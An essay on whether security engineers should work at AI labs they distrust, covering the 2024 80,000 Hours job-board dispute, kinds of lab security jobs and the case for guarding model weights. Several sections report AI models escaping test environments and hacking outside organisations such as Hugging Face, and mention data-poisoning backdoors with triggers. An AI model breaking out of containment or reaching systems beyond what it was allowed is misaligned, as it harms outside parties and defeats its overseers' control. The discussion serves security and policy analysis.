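# Security engineering jobs at AI labs whose safety culture is in doubt

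## How the question arose

Companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ security engineers to protect the models from thieves, spies and saboteurs. Some engineers who could do this work well distrust the companies that offer it. They believe the people in charge are taking reckless risks with a dangerous technology, and they are unsure whether guarding it reduces the danger or helps the company advance. Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, first publicly debated the question in July 2024. That debate was about OpenAI, but by late 2026 the same doubt extended to its rivals.

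Suppose an engineer who has spent ten years protecting banks gets an offer from such a company to stop outsiders from copying its models. The engineer has read the open letters of researchers who resigned because they thought the company careless, and would never take a job making the models more capable. But a stolen model might be worse still, and somebody has to prevent the theft. To think the offer through, the engineer has to distinguish a few terms.

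An AI lab here means a company that trains the most capable models. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies that file and has enough computing power can run the model and remove the safeguards the lab built in. Thieves can get the file in several ways. *AI security*, a 2026 career profile by 80,000 Hours, mentions side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from the physical behaviour of the chips, and employees who copy files to a personal account.

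Security is the work of protecting a lab's models, code, systems and people from theft, intrusion and tampering. Safety is the work of preventing the lab's AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems themselves behave badly. Safety culture, which is harder to observe, is the degree to which a lab in practice puts safety ahead of speed and profit and lets its staff raise concerns. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (October 2026) argues that written rules need such a culture behind them, because people determined to game a rule will find a way. The essay appeared in the week when David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

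A lab can have good security and poor safety, or the reverse. Strong security keeps other people from copying a model, but it doesn't stop the lab from releasing one that helps a terrorist or training one that its own staff cannot control. A lab full of conscientious researchers, meanwhile, may leave its weights where a competent criminal can reach them. Even a lab that is careless about safety has a commercial motive to protect its weights, since a competitor who had them would get for free what the lab spent heavily to train. A person can therefore think badly of a lab's safety culture and still see value in its security team.

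The separation is incomplete, though, because the intruder may be the model. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated computer during training, got online and sent an email. Engineers who know how to contain a human attacker have much of the skill needed to contain such a model, and some labs hire them for this purpose.

### The job-board dispute of 2024

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit careers adviser that grew out of effective altruism. Its staff hand-pick the openings on its job board, and many people in the movement treat the board as a list of recommendations. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, published on 3 July 2024, Raemon (2024) asked the organisation to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI altogether.

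The grievances concerned OpenAI's recent conduct. The company had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but according to Raemon it came nowhere close to providing it. It disbanded the team when its leader, Jan Leike, left. It had also widely used agreements that forbade people to criticise it or to reveal that the agreements existed. Helen Toner, a former board member, had described how the chief executive, Sam Altman, kept information from the board. Several former employees thought the safety culture was not on track to handle human-level general AI. Raemon thought some people might still do useful work there, but they would need unusual skill and a good deal of inside knowledge, and a public job board cannot select for either.

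The hardest case among the objections Raemon anticipated was jobs like "security research engineer". It seemed plainly good for OpenAI to have competent people in these jobs, and the benefit probably did not depend on a good safety culture. Raemon found this objection somewhat plausible but still wanted the jobs off the job board, arguing that OpenAI had exploited the movement and could find its own security staff. Raemon admitted to having no "slam dunk" argument.

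Conor Barnes, who runs the board, answered in less than two hours. Barnes shared much of the distrust but said the board points people to roles where they can work on an important problem or build the skills to do so, and does not endorse the organisations. In the month before, 80,000 Hours had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Barnes defended the security posts by arguing that a leak would be bad for the world even if OpenAI were reckless.

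That was already a retreat from an older policy. According to a comment under Raemon's post by Remmelt, a critic, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours wrote as late as February 2024 that even non-safety jobs at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, and gave this as the core reason for listing them. Remmelt had complained by email more than a year before Raemon's post and got one listing removed.

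On 4 July Raemon stopped contesting the security jobs, accepting that keeping them listed was at least reasonable but still disagreeing weakly "for reasons that don't seem worth getting into here". The argument moved to research jobs that OpenAI labelled as safety work. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that one of them, on a team called Alignment Science, was really a job making models more capable. The charge was safetywashing, which means presenting work as safety work for the sake of the company's image. Barnes was more inclined to believe the team descriptions, but said that if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, that would count against listing its jobs.

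Other critics also exempted security jobs. Habryka, among the harshest in the thread, drafted a warning that likened working at OpenAI to working at a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing its harm, and advised against every role there outside computer security and safety. Geoffrey Miller made no exceptions and wanted the movement to stigmatise the whole industry. Commenters under Raemon's post often agreed that security jobs are different but rarely debated whether they are. The post had briefly argued for delisting them on the grounds that OpenAI had exploited the movement and should find its own security staff, but Raemon chose not to develop the argument in the replies.

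80,000 Hours did change its description of OpenAI on the job board. At the start of July, the description called OpenAI a "leading" company, linked to an article on the "considerations" around working there, and said the company was in the news over its safety work. One commenter, peterbarnett, thought this gave far too positive an impression, and Barnes admitted having neglected the description. On 5 July, Barnes announced new wording, which said that 80,000 Hours recommended specific positions at OpenAI and did not necessarily recommend others. Raemon said this was still pretty insufficient, and on 24 July another reader, Linda Linsefors, reported being unable to find the disclaimer.

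80,000 Hours revised its wording again on 8 August. It replaced "leading" with "frontier", which Raemon had suggested because the word describes what the company makes without praising it. It now said that it "posted" opportunities, where before it had "recommended" positions. It also changed "considerations" to "concerns about doing harm", for Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI, and added a sentence pointing to concerns about how OpenAI treated its staff. Raemon accepted the revision as an improvement, and the security listings stayed up throughout.

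### What 80,000 Hours advises now

The article behind those links is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). 80,000 Hours last revised it substantially in August 2024 and has since made small additions, such as a passage on OpenAI's legal struggle in 2025 over control by its nonprofit parent. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained that they had decided to revise it in May 2024 because events of the preceding year had made them more worried about work at the labs, so the revision was not simply a response to the thread.

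80,000 Hours' verdict on lab jobs in general is "it's complicated". It expects most roles to speed up the building of dangerous systems, and advises readers to avoid those roles unless they strongly trust the company's leadership. It makes an exception for security, guessing that securing powerful systems is beneficial "regardless of how responsible the company is overall", while working in communications is not. The article draws on three surveys of people whom the organisation regards as experts, but it offers no separate evidence for its guess about security.

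The warnings on the job board itself have become much blunter. In October 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Google DeepMind* page described the lab in friendly terms and linked to arguments for and against working at such a lab. By March 2026, the *OpenAI* page said that 80,000 Hours did "not recommend almost any roles" there. It listed 30 anyway, on the grounds that safety and security work at OpenAI could be extremely important if the company builds AI of human-level generality in the next decade. In November 2026, the *Anthropic* page described the leading labs as a group as "gambling with our future". It advised readers to take a safety role at one only if they were confident in the case for its impact, compared with their other options, and had run that case past other people.

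80,000 Hours was still listing jobs at AI labs in November 2026, with 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind under the heading of safety, policy and security. It does not count the security jobs separately. The page with these figures did not include Meta or xAI, but it covers only featured organisations, so their absence does not prove that 80,000 Hours refuses to list them.

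Listings also appear on the effective altruism movement's separate *Opportunities Board*, which takes most of its entries from 80,000 Hours and another careers adviser, Probably Good. In 2026 the board listed an Anthropic post in offensive security, which means attacking the lab's own systems to find their weak points, with the tag "Direct high impact on an important cause". A listing can therefore reach people who never open the page with the warning on it.

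The 2026 security profile differs in tone from the board. 80,000 Hours describes security as a field short of people, especially in infrastructure security, hardware and the verification of agreements on AI, and tells experienced professionals that they could start applying at once. It describes protection against outside attackers as especially suited to the labs, but also names other employers: government bodies, think tanks such as RAND, and start-ups that sell security to the labs. The drawbacks it lists are that the work may become outdated quickly and that colleagues may know little about security. It does not list the possibility that the employer does not deserve help. An engineer who reads only the profile will get a more favourable view of a lab job than one who reads the warning on Anthropic's page, though 80,000 Hours wrote both.

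The warnings have become sterner partly because distrust is no longer limited to one company. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every leading lab to underinvest in safety. Yet 80,000 Hours has not told people to stay out. On 30 November 2026 Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, urged the organisation's audience to move into AI safety within weeks. She also passed on a funder's list of the most useful things to do, which included influencing the AI companies as an employee or from outside.

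### Taking, promoting and withholding

Some of the disagreement in 2024 came from people answering different questions. One was whether a particular engineer should take a particular job, which depends on what the team does, how much better the engineer is than the next candidate, and what the engineer would do otherwise. Raemon never denied that taking such a job could be right for someone.

Whether an adviser should promote the job is a separate question, because an adviser writes for strangers. A commenter named Elizabeth asked whose plans a listing would change for the better. Elizabeth could think of nobody in the case of safety research at OpenAI, since anyone good enough already knew that the company was hiring. Elizabeth excluded security posts from this challenge because a skilled security engineer might never have thought of applying, which is a real argument for advertising those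 posts. But Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in the same thread, under Raemon's post, that many readers will take a listing as praise for the employer despite any disclaimer. Cotton-Barratt proposed splitting the job board into one section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another for every role that might do good.

Another question is whether a whole community should withhold its talent to put pressure on a lab. That depends less on the merits of a single post than on whether the lab would notice. Ben Millwood doubted that anyone at OpenAI would worry about a job board. Raemon agreed that the movement had no bargaining power, but cared about how the listings affected the movement's own judgement. Two years later, Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* was more hopeful about leverage. Wiblin thinks the labs are scared that their staff will come to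 see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit the people they need.

A person can give different answers to these questions without contradiction. An engineer may do good in a job that an adviser would be wrong to advertise to thousands of less suitable people. Anyone who favours a boycott still has to decide whether it covers the people who protect the model weights. Habryka's draft warning exempted them, but Miller, who thought stigma works only if the message is crystal clear, exempted nobody.

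## Working out what a security job at a lab does

An exemption for "security" like Habryka's would cover many people whose work has nothing to do with the model weights. One job on OpenAI's careers site, "Account Director, Cyber", is in the sales department. 80,000 Hours's security profile warns that many AI security jobs are conventional cybersecurity with AI tools, which it considers useful but not its focus. So the engineer with the bank background has to find out what the job involves to know whether arguments about stolen models apply to it.

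### Kinds of security job

It helps to ask whom the work protects, what the lab gains from it commercially, and how directly it lowers the risk of a catastrophe. The table gives the usual answers, though a single job often combines work from several rows.

| Work | Whom it protects | What the lab gains | How directly it lowers the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training systems | The lab, and anyone a thief could harm with the model | Rivals cannot copy an expensive product | Directly, if the model is dangerous in a thief's hands |
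| Company IT and suppliers | Staff and business records | Fewer interruptions and leaks | Indirectly, by closing routes to the weights |
| Hardware and data centres | The machines that hold the weights | Reliable computing power | Directly, mainly against spies with large resources |
| Insider risk | The lab, against its own staff and contractors | Trade secrets stay secret | Directly when the target is the weights, otherwise hardly |
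| Commercial products | Customers and their data | Sales to cautious customers | Usually little |
| Misuse of released models | The misusers' possible victims | Grounds for keeping the model on sale | Directly for mass-casualty misuse, little for fraud |
| AI's hacking abilities | Depends on who uses the results | Evidence for release decisions, sometimes a better product | Uncertain, since the work can also improve attacks |
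| Containing the lab's own AI agents | The lab, and outsiders whose systems an agent might enter | Wider use of agents | Directly |

Barnes's argument about leaks was about the top row. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* joins a team that designs the cryptography protecting weights and training data, and the system that people and programs use to prove their identity before using the training machines. The team also runs a security programme for the company's software developers, so even this job involves some general upkeep.

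Securing company IT may help prevent a catastrophe, because a thief who wants a model's weights may well start with an employee's laptop. At Anthropic, the lead engineer for corporate security looks after laptops, phones, office networks and bought-in software. How much the job matters depends on how well the lab separates its office systems from its training systems, which a candidate can ask about at interview.

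Hardware security work has less to do with a lab's product and more to do with stopping spies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights among the ten most important projects in the field. The paper also calls for public investment in protections that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". A lab has less reason to fill a post well when it gains little from the work, which is a reason to look closely at such posts. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs, and they disclosed that the firm could profit from several of the recommendations.

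Insider-risk work is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* looks for abuse of access and theft of intellectual property, and supplies evidence to the personnel and legal departments. Such an engineer might catch a spy copying the model weights, but a lab could also use the same tools against staff who raise concerns.

The department named at the top of an advertisement is a better guide to the work than the job title, but it isn't perfect. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Security Engineer* is in the security department but serves important public-sector customers. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* fits two rows of the table, because the investigator pursues both people who try to break into OpenAI and people who misuse its models.

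An engineer who is unwilling to make models more capable should be most careful with jobs that involve research into AI's hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* sits in the Safety Systems department, and the company describes reducing such risks as paramount to its "ability to continue deploying models safely", which is both a safety purpose and a commercial one. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Agent Engineer* post is for an expert in attack who will build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In one of Anthropic's red-team jobs, engineers build autonomous systems and the defences against them, work the company places at the intersection of "AI capabilities research, security, and policy". Building a better automated attacker to test defences also improves AI's hacking abilities, so the candidate needs to know who else in the company will get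 it.

### When the intruder is the lab's own model

The newest of these jobs is containing the lab's own agents. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, besides theft, it now has to deal with its own models hacking their way out of its systems and with attackers using AI models to get in. OpenAI has advertised for a *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* to prepare the company for "advanced AI agent insiders", and for a *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* to defend the agents that do a growing share of its programming and research.

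The danger became public in the summer of 2026, when one lab after another disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI was the first, on 21 July. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models escaped from an internal test, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, but the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

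Anthropic then reviewed its records of more than 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). By September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents. The British government's AI Security Institute separately reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests.

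Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors had given the Meta and Anthropic models access to the open internet, whereas OpenAI's agent gained access on its own.

Google's case was the earliest of the incidents but the last to become public. Its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Irregular, which ran the test, alerted Google in late July. Google told the three companies and the federal authorities, but the public learned of it only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* made inquiries. Google argued that the event did not warrant disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped when it recognised the mistake. Its head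 of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model had "acted appropriately". Outside observers called it a serious failure of containment.

The Meta and Anthropic disclosures also involved Irregular's tests, and OpenAI reported a further case from one of those tests. An engineer who guards a lab's own computing clusters could therefore have done excellent work all year without preventing those intrusions. Anthropic maintains that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents it reported in July, but admits that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. OpenAI's failure was internal. One of its teams noticed an agent misbehaving in late May, but the people who led the response to a related incident on 5 July did not understand what that behaviour meant.

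The labs have since treated containment as a job for security staff. At Anthropic the shift began in April, before any of these disclosures, when the security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and it paused most new features. OpenAI also redirected staff and paused part of its training.

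This kind of security work most clearly protects strangers, such as the people at Hugging Face. It also has obvious commercial value. OpenAI has been restarting its paused research as the new controls are put in place, so building them brings the restart forward. Customers care about security too. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead as saying that security was "moving up" among the criteria companies use to choose technology partners.

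### Reading three advertisements

OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* comes close to the job that Barnes defended. The advertisement opens by describing the security team as "committed to supporting all products and research" and listing "enabling researchers" among its principles. Those phrases will worry a sceptic, but they describe the department and reveal little about this particular job, because OpenAI opens its advertisements for insider-risk work and for attacking its own products with the same sentences.

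The job has four listed duties. The first is to build controls against sophisticated attackers and insiders, and the second is to work with other teams to get those controls installed. The third covers encrypting the saved copies of a model in training, isolating networks, and managing the keys and identities that machines use. These three are defensive. The fourth is to take "a generalist approach" and adapt to evolving challenges, which mostly lets a manager assign other work. None of these duties helps to sell a product, but the work has a commercial element because the team protects both the research and the production environments. The controls that keep a thief from the weights also keep the products running and the next model in training.

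Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* job is harder to interpret. It exists because of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published safety framework, which sets out the protections the lab will have in place before its models reach given capabilities. The engineer runs experiments of about six months each, including a mock research environment under extreme isolation, a way for researchers to use a model without direct access to its weights, and a way to prove mathematically which model is running. These are defensive, and Anthropic wants candidates who are curious about what it would take to resist a nation state. A project on AI tools that find and patch vulnerabilities is also defensive, but such tools could become a product.

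Candidates should question the duties that concern productivity. The engineer works alongside the teams that train the models, measures how much the isolation slows them down and documents where their work breaks. Managers need those figures to decide how much protection to adopt, but they could also use them to justify refusing it. As the advertisement describes it, the policy commits Anthropic to launching the projects, and the company expects some to fail, so it could keep that commitment and end up no better protected. The most important duty is bringing successful experiments into production, and a candidate should ask which earlier experiments got that far. In another version of the advertisement, Anthropic concedes that the security these systems will eventually require is "well beyond where the industry operates today".

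OpenAI's *Field Security Specialist (Cyber Security Solutions Engineer)*, based in Singapore, is a sales job. The specialist works in the Technical Success department and handles customers' "pre-sales needs". Of the seven listed duties, five are about selling or improving the product: finding uses for it in a customer's business, giving demonstrations, explaining its value to executives and practitioners, writing materials on "objection handling" and "competitive positioning", and reporting customers' wishes to the product teams. The other two, planning trials with safety limits and advising on safe set-up, protect the customer. A hospital or bank might end up with fewer security holes in its software as a result, which has some value. But none of the duties involves protecting OpenAI's weights or containing its models, so the argument that theft of the weights would be bad for the world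 doesn't support taking this job.

### Barnes's tests

Barnes faced a similar problem with OpenAI's safety jobs in 2024 and responded by looking at teams more than at individual advertisements. Barnes would count it against a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal changed to one less focused on safety. 80,000 Hours already lacked confidence in some OpenAI jobs that sounded like safety work, so it was not listing them. Barnes saw an extra risk that the Safety Systems team's work would blend into product work.

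Raemon thought this relied too much on the company's own descriptions. OpenAI had broken its promise of computing power, so its written statements were weak evidence of what a job entailed. Even without lying, a lab might describe a job ambiguously or sincerely believe that a team was useful when it was not.

The publication test doesn't work for most security teams. Publishing the details of how a team protects the weights would help thieves, so a candidate can learn almost nothing from a year without publications. Anthropic's Security Labs engineer writes up results for decisions inside the company, and would fail the test even if every experiment succeeded. The test makes more sense for people who study AI's hacking abilities, who can publish a good deal safely, though a finding that a model is a formidable hacker also advertises the model. Incident reports provide some of the missing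 information. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face case shows roughly when its staff first noticed signs of trouble. But a report like that appears only after something has gone wrong, and Google's case shows that a lab may not volunteer one.

The test of stated goals carries over better, because a lab has to describe even its secret work in public when it recruits. Raemon's objection is also weaker here, since a lab might well exaggerate how defensive a job is but has little reason to exaggerate how commercial it is. If the description moves towards products, a candidate can probably believe it.

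### How the job can change after hiring

One OpenAI listing has moved in that direction. An older copy advertised for an offensive security engineer for "Agent Security", who would run open-ended attack exercises, help the defensive teams detect and respond to intruders, and test the company's products. A later copy with the same listing number is titled *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products*, and its duties centre on testing products built on AI agents. This is a shift of emphasis, since the older job already included product testing, and testing products as widely used as OpenAI's is still useful. But someone who joined for the broader work could now find themselves mostly testing products that OpenAI sells.

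Other jobs have mixed aims from the start. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security* role is on a team whose mission is to "accelerate the secure evolution of agentic AI systems". A manager under pressure could stress either "accelerate" or "secure".

Safety frameworks also put pressure on the security team. When a lab has promised certain protections before a model reaches a given capability level, unfinished security work can hold up a launch. This makes the security team important, but it also gives everyone else a reason to want the work declared finished. Anthropic has advertised for someone to make sure that it meets its Responsible Scaling Policy commitments "on aggressive timelines".

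Reassignment can be quicker than any of this. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to security work, but a company that can move so many people can also move some of them back to product work before a big release.

Applicants should save a copy of the advertisement on the day they apply, because labs revise them in place. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) went up in February and had changed by late August under the same listing number. Once an engineer starts work, their own calendar is the best evidence of what the job involves. If most of the weeks in a half-year went to product launches and customers' questionnaires, the job is no longer mainly security engineering, whatever its title. Another sign is a new reporting line into a product department, or a performance review that rewards on-time launches and ignores weaknesses found. Some diversions are legitimate and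 short. When Anthropic moved its product engineers, it set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its earlier work, and a security engineer sent to help with a launch can ask for similar criteria in writing.

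## The case that protecting models helps whatever the lab's culture

Suppose the engineer finds a job that really does consist of guarding model weights, but at a company the engineer distrusts. The argument for taking it goes like this:

1. A stolen model is dangerous whoever built it, because the thief can remove its safeguards.
2. Even a reckless lab wants to keep its models from competitors, so it will let its security staff do their work.
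3. Security work adds little to what the models can do.
4. Security work therefore does good even at a lab with a poor safety culture.

Barnes stated the core of this argument in a few lines in 2024, but parts of it are older, and the people who first proposed them had a more trustworthy lab in mind.

### Where the argument came from

In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, who both worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested that some people who worry about global catastrophes should train in information security. They expected states and others to try to steal from the leading AI projects. Successful theft might let malicious or careless people be the first to use a world-changing system, and might lead developers to race each other more hastily. A security specialist could do a lot of good by being better at the job than whoever would otherwise have it, or by understanding the dangers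 of AI better. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that there was demand for 3 to 15 such people at the time, mostly in AI.

Their worry about careless thieves makes most sense if the lab that loses the model is more careful. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, came closer to saying so in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He wanted "the people with good values" to control more of the powerful systems, and treated a successful and careful lab as a separate part of the same plan. (He reminded listeners that his wife is Anthropic's president.) But he also argued that nobody should want just anyone to be able to steal a system and retrain it, whichever danger from AI they have in mind, and this argument doesn't depend on the original owner being careful.

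Barnes then made the argument without relying on a careful lab. The 2026 security profile by 80,000 Hours widened the case by adding the containment of AI systems and the verification of international agreements to the older concern about theft. A treaty to stop an arms race, for example, needs people who can check what each side is training. 80,000 Hours mostly points readers to think tanks and specialist firms for that work, so someone persuaded by the case for verification may not need a lab job.

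The argument is weaker if the lab is reckless, because theft by a careless thief then worsens an already dangerous situation rather than making a fairly safe one dangerous. But the thief takes a copy and the lab keeps the original, so the theft still leaves two dangerous owners instead of one. The second owner matters less the more likely the lab is to cause a disaster by itself, and someone who thinks such a disaster nearly certain has little reason to guard the lab's models.

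### What a thief gets

A thief who has the weights can skip the training run, which costs billions of dollars for the most powerful models, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The thief can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they choose. As Karnofsky explained to Wiblin and Harris, this can undo whatever the lab did to make the model behave well. Two equally capable models are therefore about equally dangerous once stolen, even if one comes from a conscientious lab and the other from a careless one.

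The danger depends much more on what the model can do and how soon the thief could have got something as good another way. The best Chinese models score about as well on tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), and most of the Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. At that rate, a model's weights lose much of their value to a thief in little more than half a year. A security team is therefore protecting a lead of some months, mainly on the newest models and unreleased ones. Karnofsky thinks months could matter a great deal once AI is very powerful, because the lab might have a better system by the time anyone steals the old one.

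Some of the catching up doesn't involve stolen weights. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the companies sent millions of requests to American models through pools of paid accounts and intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. An engineer who encrypts the weights can't prevent this. The agencies' remedies, such as checking customers' identities and giving suspected copiers worse answers, are jobs for the people who run the product.

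Distillation has limits, however. In early 2025, Brundage pointed out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that DeepSeek's R1 model was still weaker than OpenAI's best, even if DeepSeek had distilled it partly from an OpenAI model. Distillation also requires seeing a model's answers, so guarding weights is most useful when few people have access to the model. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, only a small number of partners could use it, and theft was one of the few ways for anyone else to get it.

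An attacker might also prefer to tamper with a model rather than steal it. 80,000 Hours' security profile describes how someone could poison the training data so that a model misbehaves when its input contains a certain trigger, or secretly works for the attacker. This may be easier than stealing the weights, because a data centre can tightly limit what goes out, but training requires enormous amounts of outside data. The lab would supply the tampered model to its customers, so preventing this protects the public even if the lab's leaders care only about sales.

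### Why security adds little to a model's abilities

Most jobs at an AI lab help it build more powerful systems sooner. 80,000 Hours argues in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, including protecting model weights, speed up this work less than most jobs do and might in some cases slow the lab down.

Security work is less likely to speed up AI development than alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment research produced reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. This made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. Encrypting a model's saved copies has no such side effect because it doesn't improve the model's answers.

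The claim that protecting models helps whatever the lab's culture holds up well for work that protects weights, though not for some other jobs called security, such as building AI agents that attack computer systems. It holds best for the measures that researchers complain about, such as halving the number of people with access to the newest model, which would probably make the next one take longer to build. A lab that puts speed first will be reluctant to allow that, which is a problem for the claim that it will let security staff do their work.

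### Where the lab's interest ends

Barnes expected that even a reckless OpenAI would "not want their model to leak out to competitors". He was less confident in the company's support for safety research, and accepted in the thread under Raemon's post that safety researchers there might lack political power and come second to the people making models more capable. Another commenter, Rebecca, thought newcomers would be surprised by how much internal politics had kept their predecessors from doing their jobs. A lab can ignore its alignment researchers and still have a product to sell in the short term, but it has a commercial reason to listen to the people guarding its weights, because a competitor that obtained the weights could sell the same product.

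The labs' behaviour supports Barnes's view when it comes to competitors. Although they compete fiercely for the same customers, several large Western labs promised earlier in 2026 to work together against distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Each lab loses money when a rival copies its model, which gives it a reason to prevent copying whatever its safety culture.

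But a lab can have a model stolen without bearing much of the harm. Thieves who copy a model leave the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed, unlike money missing from a bank account. Brundage observes that the public might never learn of such a theft, so users and national security could suffer without the company losing money or reputation. A company that thinks only of its own losses will spend too little on preventing theft.

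There is some evidence that labs spent too little on security. In May 2024, RAND published a list of measures that labs should take first (RAND 2024). They included keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, hiring outsiders to test the defences and setting up programmes against insider threats. RAND judged that labs could adopt every one of these within a year, and that none was in wide use. Labs already wanted to keep their models from competitors, but that had not led them to take these basic measures. They have done more since then, but their record up to 2024 is a reason to doubt that self-interest is enough.

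A lab's self-interest protects its models even less against states. RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, and that the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance. A lab could keep out nearly all amateurs and most criminals and still be easy for such a state to break into.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wrote that the labs were still "operating like commercial tech companies" while foreign intelligence services were very likely targeting them. Arnold was replying to opponents of strict regulation, who argue that the labs have reason enough to behave responsibly because they don't want China to dominate the field either. By December 2026, assessments still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels,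 too low to keep out a highly capable state. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do far more and should be required to, presumably because she doubts that they will act unprompted.

### What it costs to keep out a state

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at both companies, told the *Financial Times* that the companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what their own employees can see. She also warned that this could slow their model development, according to *The Free Press Journal*.

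A researcher who can now start an experiment in minutes would have to wait for approval, perhaps for the experiment and again for the software it uses. A false alarm could lock the researcher out until a colleague had time to investigate. Some experiments would become impractical because a large file of results could conceal information about the weights and so couldn't leave the isolated network. This would most affect researchers who study the inner workings of models, because they work with such files. Fewer people, and fewer of the AI agents that now do much of the programming, would have access to the newest model. Teams would hear less about each other's results.

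Replacing outside software is also slow. AI researchers depend on many programs written outside the lab, any of which could give an attacker a way in. A lab can write its own replacements, but this takes engineers away from other work, and a new tool with a few hundred users will have flaws that developers of a popular one fixed years ago.

The same restrictions slow safety research, possibly more than they slow other research. Much of it now consists of experimenting on the most capable model available, which is hard without wide access to that model. A security engineer at a careless lab could therefore do the job well and still obstruct the safety researchers whose work the engineer most admires. The lab would have no particular reason to give those researchers priority access, as a lab that cared about safety could.

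A lab also can't put off the expense until the danger is obvious. Karnofsky warned that security is not something a company can "bolt onto" itself overnight, because the habits and systems take years to build. Managers have to accept slower research now to protect models that don't exist yet, while their competitors may not be doing the same. Brundage thought in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest rival, and that a measure that halved the speed of research would be "simply untenable" for any of them. Labs also find it hard to prove to each other how secure they are, so each can suspect the others of cutting corners.

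Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed in line with this reasoning. Anthropic used to promise in the policy that it would pause development if the required protections weren't ready in time. In February, Anthropic (2026) released a new version of this voluntary policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company now holds that some of the old commitments, including one to a RAND security level, make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. That may be right, but it means an engineer's chance to build the strongest protections there will depend partly on what Anthropic's competitors decide.

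Labs do sometimes accept substantial delays and restrictions on their work. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and set strict limits on the computers used for development, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report from December 2026. The delay was substantial, since six weeks is about a fifth of the lead that American models have over Chinese ones. However, this is the company's own account, and it comes from a year when Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems and the whole industry was under scrutiny. It is weaker evidence of what a lab would do in a quiet year, and the engineer in this example is considering a lab with less concern for safety than Anthropic professes.

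### Whether protection against states is hopeless

Protecting a model may be worth the expense even if the best attackers will eventually get in. In the 2023 interview, Wiblin objected that even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which a large state could easily afford. Karnofsky answered that people often fail at really hard things, even with a billion dollars to spend. The thieves might bungle several attempts, and the lab would gain months each time. They might also have to risk getting caught, and governments could impose serious consequences if they were.

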